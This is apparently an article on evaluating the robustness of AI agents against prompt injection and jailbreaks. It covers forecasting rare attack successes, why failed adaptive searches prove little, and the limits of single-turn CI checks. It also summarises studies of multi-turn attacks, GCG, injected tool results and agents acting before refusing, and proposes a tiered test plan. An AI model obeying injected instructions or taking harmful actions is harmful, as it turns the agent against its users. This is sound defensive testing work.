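Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries then lowers the left side of the equation by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If each further tenfold increase lowers it by another third, the forecast is as follows.

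| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly find nothing in this example. The aggregate risk, meaning the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour, combines all the individual probabilities:

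$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

It can be high even if no single query is likely to work.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which Anthropic has since replaced, using machine-written requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The method underestimated that probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The method is accurate enough to separate a negligible risk from a serious one, but not for a developer to rely on the exact figure.

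Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because sampling full answers takes a lot of compute. In a smaller test that sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that later queries resemble the sample, which is reasonable for curious users but not for an attacker who learns from earlier attempts. For example, the agent swarm's success rate against Gemini 4 Argon rose faster than it would have if its attempts were independent, although this could be due to chance.

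A small sample can also miss a rare kind of attack. In the *APort Vault* replays, attacks from eight sessions produced most of the successes. A curve fitted to a sample without those attacks could not predict their success. Even when the sample is representative, the forecast uses only ten values, so a few unusual queries can change it a lot.

How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over increases of up to about a thousandfold in the number of queries. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, which is about twice as far on a logarithmic scale. They nonetheless think that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on that scale than they tested.

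### When a search finds nothing

Another way to look for rare failures is to use an adaptive attack. Jones and colleagues warn that a search can miss a weakness by exploring the wrong kind of attack or by getting stuck. A search that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret.

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, faced this problem with their defence. They trained an agent to respond to a tool result containing an injection as the original model would have responded if the injection were absent. On the open model Gemma-4-12B, this cut the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried PISmith, a program that learns to write better injections by repeatedly attacking the target. For most combinations of model and defence, PISmith never received a reward, so it had nothing to learn from.

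Dhouib and colleagues leave their failed optimization runs out of their results rather than report them as a success rate of zero against adaptive attacks. They write that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limit their claims to static attacks.

Caution is justified because the outcome of a search for attack texts depends heavily on where it starts. Against the same defence, one search could start with texts that have a one-in-10,000 chance of working, and another with texts that have a 1% chance. In the first search, 1,000 attempts have a 90% chance of all failing. In the second, about ten of 1,000 attempts should succeed, and the search can build on those.

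A failed attack can make a defense look stronger than it is. SecAlign's developers reported that GCG almost never succeeded against it. Pandya and colleagues later found that GCG did about as well when it picked candidate tokens at random as when it used gradients. ASTRA succeeded far more often on the same defended models, so much of the earlier failure evidently came from GCG's weakness as an attack.

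A tester can do several things to make a failed search more informative:

- Run the same search against the undefended agent, where it should succeed.
- Give partial credit for attacks that come close.
- Repeat the search from several random starting points, as Pandya and colleagues recommend.
- Use a stronger attacker and tell it how the defence works.

If the search still finds nothing, the accurate conclusion is that this attacker found no weakness within this budget.

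### What official guidance asks for

CAISI's advice on agent hijacking is the most specific about method. It recommends building attacks for the system under test, reporting results separately for each malicious task, and repeating attempts in applications where an attacker could also repeat them. This last condition ties the number of attempts to what a real attacker could do. CAISI's own experiment used 25 attempts as a demonstration, not as a required minimum.

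The agency's formal guidance has concentrated on a different kind of test, the automated benchmark. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft standard, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 that covers only these benchmarks. CAISI acknowledges that they can't meet every aim of an evaluation, and it expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

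The government has since changed the centre's name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). That document covers agents that take harmful actions without anyone's instruction, so its definition of an incident excludes agents hijacked by an attacker.

In November 2026 NIST also published a draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which is open for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and NIST (2026) says it focuses on attacks against agents. Evaluators can use these categories to describe an attacker, and NIST intends them as a basis for later standards and practice guides.

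International guidance has a similar gap. In July 2026, a network of government AI institutes published a best-practice document for evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). The network excluded red-team testing of safeguards and evaluations of agents from the document's scope, although it said that many of the practices apply to agent evaluations.

Under UK AISI's 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, developers should first state which attackers a safeguard must stop and under what assumptions, then gather evidence that it stops them. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach to models that pose systemic risks. Evaluators should match the ability of relevant misusers to draw out what the model can do, and should test safeguards under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. The code doesn't specify a number of attempts, so developers still have to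 justify one.

### What to state beside the attack success rate

The table lists what readers need to interpret an attack success rate. The entries describe an invented test of a planted web page.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Controls the text of one page; can't see the user's request or the system prompt |
| Goals and tasks | 40 goals, each tested with 50 user tasks that the attacker hadn't practised on |
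| Live attempts | One per visit, with no feedback |
| Practice | 5,000 queries per search on an imitation of the agent, with full feedback and lessons carried between goals |
| Turns and length | One planted passage of up to 500 tokens |
| Attacker's resources | A named model, $400 of computation and 20 hours of expert work |
| Target | Model version, temperature and active defences; test account exempt from bans |
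| Judge | A program checks for the forbidden action; people review all successes and 200 failures |
| Result | 12 of 6,000 visits (0.2%), covering 5 of 40 goals |
| Variation | Three separate searches, with success rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% |
| Trend | Success in practice was still rising at 5,000 queries |
| Check on the search | The same search succeeded in 35% of visits to the undefended agent |
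| Exposure | 10,000 expected visits, so about 20 successes |
| Usefulness | The agent completed 82% of user tasks normally and 78% under attack |

Usefulness belongs in the list because an agent that does very little is hard to hijack. In Dhouib and colleagues' tests on Gemma, a filter called PromptGuard 2 cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 16.1%. But the filter deletes the entire tool result when it flags one, and the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%.

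## What single-turn CI checks can and cannot show

Developers change an agent's prompts, tools and settings too often to run a large adaptive search for attacks every time. Many rely on a continuous integration (CI) check, a test that runs automatically whenever the software changes and can block a release. In a typical check, a program sends each of a few hundred stored attack prompts to the agent once, and a judge marks each response as safe or unsafe. The release goes ahead if enough responses are safe. This is a good way to notice that a change has made the agent worse, but a pass is weak evidence that the agent would resist an attacker who can try again, continue the conversation or write new attacks.

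### How developers set up a check

OpenAI's *Red teaming* page for developers recommends the open-source testing tool Promptfoo. Promptfoo's guide, *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security*, gives ready-made examples. One runs whenever someone proposes a change to a prompt, and fails the build if any test fails. A looser one requires 95% of tests to pass. A third generates attacks and runs them every night. Developers can also save generated attacks and rerun them unchanged.

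Small details in these examples affect what a pass means. The first check runs only when someone edits a prompt file or the test configuration, so adding a tool or loosening a permission might not trigger it. Promptfoo counts errors separately from failures, and neither threshold includes errors, so a run could pass even if most tests time out and only a few finish. The guide also suggests caching, and one example keeps results for 24 hours. A rerun within that time may return the stored response, which adds no evidence about what the agent would do on a second try.

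Open tools support multi-turn tests as well as single-turn ones. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* lists static single-turn attacks as one category among several, and its *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* advises developers to combine single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* describes both scripted and adaptive attacks in another open toolkit. The toolkit's version of Crescendo backtracks after a refusal, and its version of PAIR restores the agent's starting state before each new attempt. The adaptive attacks cost more because a model writes each message and another call checks whether that model has declined to play the attacker.

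Strands also scores the whole record of a run, including tool calls, which matters because agents can act before they refuse. On 3 December 2026 the evaluation company Arena published a safety ranking of 15 open models, based on 735 harmful requests taken from real conversations. According to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the ranking, agents took an action before refusing in 29.5% of cases. Some of those actions were probably harmless, but a judge that scores only the final reply would miss the harmful ones.

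### What a clean run proves

Suppose that none of n independent runs succeeds. The 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1%, which still allows a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. In general, n clean runs leave room for a success rate over N attempts of up to

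$$1-0.05^{N/n}.$$

| Clean runs | Upper limit per attempt | Upper limit over 100 attempts | Upper limit over 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Over 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% |

The true rates could be much lower, even zero. Agents with the same ASR@1 can have very different curves over repeated attempts, so the limits for repeated attempts assume the worst case, in which every goal is equally hard.

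To show that the chance of any attack succeeding in 1,000 attempts is below 5%, a tester has to show that the chance per attempt is below about 0.005%. That takes about 58,400 test runs with no successful attack, or roughly 58 for every attempt the attacker can make. At one cent per query, the runs would cost $584, which many companies could afford for a release but not for every change.

The harder problem is finding enough attacks that really differ. Running the same 300 prompts on 195 builds would also give about 58,500 runs, but would show only that those 300 prompts rarely work. Even the first 300 runs may not be independent. If the prompts are variations on 20 templates, and all versions of a template succeed or fail together, the test has only 20 independent results. The upper limit on the success rate is then 14% per attempt instead of 1%.

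An unreliable judge weakens the result further. If the judge misses 36% of successful attacks, as one did in the *APort Vault* replays, 300 apparently clean runs leave an upper limit of about 1.6% on the attack success rate.

Running each stored prompt only once can also miss prompts that work some of the time. Arena ran every request five times on each model. The models complied in about 15% of individual runs, but they complied at least once in five runs for 28.8% of requests, so a single run per request would have missed about half of those requests. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the most compliant model, the rate rose from 44.2% to 68.3%. If every request had had the same 44.2% chance of working on each independent run, about 95% would have worked at least once, so the requests must have differed a lot in difficulty.

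### Why stored attacks don't represent a new attacker

The upper limit applies to attacks drawn from the same source as the stored ones, but a real attacker can write prompts to suit the agent. In CAISI's hijacking tests, the strongest attack written for the target model succeeded about seven times as often as the strongest existing attack. Running the existing attack 58,000 times would have measured its success rate very precisely, but would not have shown that a tailored attack could succeed so much more often.

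A stored set of prompts also becomes less informative with use. When a prompt succeeds, developers fix that failure, sometimes by blocking only its wording or training on close variants. Public prompts can end up in a model's training data. The agent may then pass the test without becoming more resistant to other attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results for new models, keeps its test items private for this reason.

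Adding new attacks found on other agents to the checks helps, because some of them transfer. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the large 2025 red-teaming challenge, reports transfer rates of 15% to 50%, depending on the model. An agent that resists these attacks may still be vulnerable to one written specifically for it.

A single-turn test can leave out the part of an attack that makes it work. In the *APort Vault* replays, nearly all the successes with forged tool results needed the whole conversation, so a CI check that stored only the attacker's last messages would have missed them. A CI check can avoid this by replaying whole stored conversations, which takes a few more queries per test but doesn't require an adaptive attacker.

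### Cisco's paired tests

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports single-turn and multi-turn results for 15 closed models. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, which says the findings are meant to inform Cisco AI Defense, one of the AI security products it sells. The single-turn test used 2,006 prompts per model, and the multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks in total across the models.

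Attack success ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% in the single-turn test and from 7.9% to 88.3% in the multi-turn test. The table shows nine of the models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have since released newer models.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
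| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |

The models' ranking changed considerably between single-turn and multi-turn tests. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn attack success rate of the 15 models but the lowest multi-turn rate. Someone choosing between it and GPT-5.4 on the single-turn results would have picked GPT-5.4, which did worse in conversations.

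These results don't show how much the extra turns contributed, because nothing in the report shows that the two tests had the same goals or query budgets. The single-turn results are grouped by content such as hate speech and profanity, and the multi-turn results by categories such as murder and prompt extraction. Conley and Chang give no limit on turns or queries. If every single-turn prompt had a 2.7% chance of succeeding against GPT-5.4, ten independent attempts would reach about 24%, almost exactly the multi-turn rate. Extra attempts can't explain why all three Nova models resisted attacks better in the multi-turn test, but different goals or weaker attack messages might.

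It is also unclear what counts as one attack. The multi-turn test averaged about 4.8 "attacks" in each of its 1,456 conversations. The published figures are rates per attack, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher. Attacks within a conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the published margins of error are probably too narrow. For GPT-5.4, the margin is about 4 points if all its attacks are independent, but about 9 if only its conversations are. Chance could easily explain the order of the models with rates between 11% and 16%, which include all five Claude models.

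The study is still good evidence that a single-turn score can't replace a different, multi-turn test. The comparison between the two versions of Grok is cleaner because both were tested on the same prompts. Turning on reasoning cut the multi-turn attack success rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. A CI check should therefore use the same reasoning setting as the released agent, even if another setting is faster.

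A single-turn test suits an attacker who plants text on a web page for an agent to read, because that attacker can't continue the conversation. The test's planted text must be as good as a practised attacker could make it. Chang told Help Net Security that single-turn scores describe "scenarios that attackers don't use" (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*), which goes too far for agents.

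### What published safety scores leave out

Public scores for models often have the same gaps as CI checks. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists common problems, including small single-turn datasets, tests that use only a model's most likely answer, and comparisons that mix single-attempt and many-attempt attacks.

The newest major score is the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as a combination of five tests that reward a model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. One test checks whether refusals hold up under "common adversarial techniques". Artificial Analysis defines the refusal rate as the share of harmful requests refused, without specifying a number of turns or tries, so readers can't convert the score into an attack success rate over 100 attempts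 or in a ten-turn conversation. Artificial Analysis plans to add malicious tool calls and more sophisticated attacks.

The index also tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models without safety classifiers. This is realistic, since an attacker can run an open model without a classifier, but a company that adds its own classifier to an open model would need to test the two together.

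Gray Swan states its unit more clearly. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse include single-turn and multi-turn attacks and report the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chemical figure is 1.4%. With 100 independent attempts per goal, an attacker could succeed at least once on anywhere from 1.4% of goals, if attempts on those goals always succeed and attempts on the rest never do, to 76%, if every goal has the same chance.

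### What the checks do well

At one cent per query, 300 stored single-turn tests cost $3, so a team can run them on every change. The old and new versions of the agent also face exactly the same attacks. An adaptive search is a poor way to judge a small change because it might do better against the new version just by starting with a luckier guess.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, similarly argue for using a fixed attack budget when comparing defences. They tested every defence against the same planted attacks on two small Qwen3 models, and included a matching harmless version of each task. A program checked the output for an exact marker to decide whether an attack had succeeded, which avoided errors by a language-model judge. The table shows how many of 16 attacks succeeded on two kinds of goal.

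| Defence | Naming a forbidden action | Leaking another customer's secret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 |
| Markers around untrusted text | 11 | 9 |
| Removing tools not on an approved list | 0 | 3 |
| Removing records by customer | 16 | 0 |
| Several defences combined | 0 | 0 |

Sixteen attacks are too few to show whether the markers made leaks more likely, but the fixed budget makes the larger differences easy to interpret. The approved list stopped all the forbidden actions and had no effect on leaks, while removing other customers' records did the reverse.

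Taken alone, zero successes in 16 attacks leave an upper limit of 17% on the attack success rate. The way the defences work is stronger evidence, because the approved list removed the forbidden tool's name before the model read the text, and Alpay and Alpay confirmed this for every attack. However, their tests exclude disguised text and adaptive conversations, and a check for an exact marker can't detect a secret that the model has paraphrased.

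A program can also check each tool call after the model has proposed it and before it takes effect. If the model proposes forbidden calls at a rate R, and the program misses at most a share r of them, the rate of forbidden calls that take effect is at most

$$R_{\text{executed}}\leq rR.$$

If the model proposes a forbidden call in 90% of attacks and the program misses one in 10,000 of those calls, fewer than 0.01% of attacks succeed. An attacker who can search for the calls that the program misses could succeed more often.

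CI checks are particularly good at testing fixed rules like these. A developer can send a forbidden call directly to the permission program, without a model, and the result should be the same every time. Running the test 300 times adds almost nothing. Testing every forbidden tool, every user role and any other route to the same effect is more useful, because an agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it. No permission test will catch a chain of individually allowed calls like the archive attack described earlier.

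Requiring zero failures suits fixed rules better than a model's random behaviour. If each of 300 stored attacks has a 0.1% chance of success, about one build in four will fail even when nothing has changed. Developers may then rerun the check until it passes, which defeats its purpose.

A better threshold allows for the agent's usual failure rate. Suppose three of 300 attacks normally succeed. If the check blocks a release at eight or more successes, it will block an unchanged agent only about 1% of the time. It will catch a rise in the attack success rate from 1% to 3% about two-thirds of the time, and a rise to 10% almost always. The check therefore reliably catches large regressions, but several small ones could pass unnoticed unless the team also tracks the success rate over time.

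Conley and Chang propose holding a release if attack success rises by more than three points for any of the three riskiest attack techniques or content types. They chose three points because the margin of error for a model's full set of 2,006 prompts was at most 2.1 points. But a single technique has fewer prompts. With 100 prompts and a success rate of 37.5%, the margin is about 9.5 points, so noise alone would often exceed a three-point threshold. Their other numerical rule, a manual review when single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points, is easier to defend because it only leads to a closer look.

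### A test plan with four tiers

A team needs several tests because no single one is both quick enough to run on every change and thorough enough to approve a release. Circuit Breaker Labs' *Advanced workflows*, a testing company's guide, describes a simple version, with a quick single-turn check followed by stricter tests before deployment. The plan below adds adaptive attacks and monitoring. Its budgets are only examples for an agent with moderate risks, and the release budget in particular should be based on the threat.

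| When | Trigger | Test and budget | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each change | A change to prompts, tools, permissions, model or settings | All fixed rules, plus 300 stored attacks run once | The rules held in the tested cases, and resistance to known attacks has not dropped sharply |
| Each night | The clock, even if nothing has changed | Adaptive attacker; 40 goals, 10 attempts each, up to 5 turns; at most 2,000 queries | If no goal falls, this attacker's ASR@10 on similar goals is below about 7% |
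| Each release | A planned release, including any new model, tool or data source | Strongest available attacker; 59 goals, up to 1,000 queries each; several days of expert testing | If no goal falls, this automated attacker reaches fewer than 5% of similar goals within 1,000 queries |
| After deployment | Continuous monitoring; extra tests after an incident, a newly published attack or a provider's model update | Checks on live tool calls, rewards for outside reports, and harmless test injections | Nobody has detected a success in a stated number of runs |

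The stored attacks in the first tier should include some whole conversations and some planted tool results. Promptfoo's Retry option reruns attacks that succeeded before, which helps catch weaknesses that return. If the checks pass, the team can say that the change caused no large regression on this set, but it can't give a success rate for new attackers.

The nightly test should use fresh responses and the agent's normal temperature. It measures the share of goals reached, so the number of goals matters as well as the number of attempts. If no attack succeeds on any of 40 goals, the 95% upper limit on the share is about 7%, provided the goals are a fair sample of what attackers would want. A single success should start an investigation but shouldn't automatically block the next change, because even if the true ASR@10 is only 1%, attacks will reach at least one of the 40 goals on about a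 third of nights.

At release, the team can run adaptive searches with 1,000 queries on each of 59 goals, which takes about as many queries as the 58,400 clean single-turn runs calculated earlier. These searches provide evidence about an attacker who learns, and the results show how success grows with the budget. The team should also check the search itself in the ways described earlier, for example by running it on an undefended version of the agent. It can report the cost of a working attack, as FAR.AI does in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Even if the agent passes, a stronger attacker could succeed in its first few queries.

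After deployment, the team sees attacks that nobody thought to test. But monitoring can miss successful attacks, and a month with none detected may mean only that nobody attacked the agent. The harmless test injections help to separate these cases, because the team knows when it planted them and can measure how many the monitoring catches. If it catches 80% of them, for example, it probably catches at most 80% of real attacks, because real attackers try to stay hidden. The team should add every successful real attack to the stored set, with its full conversation and tool results, so that the next change is tested against it too.
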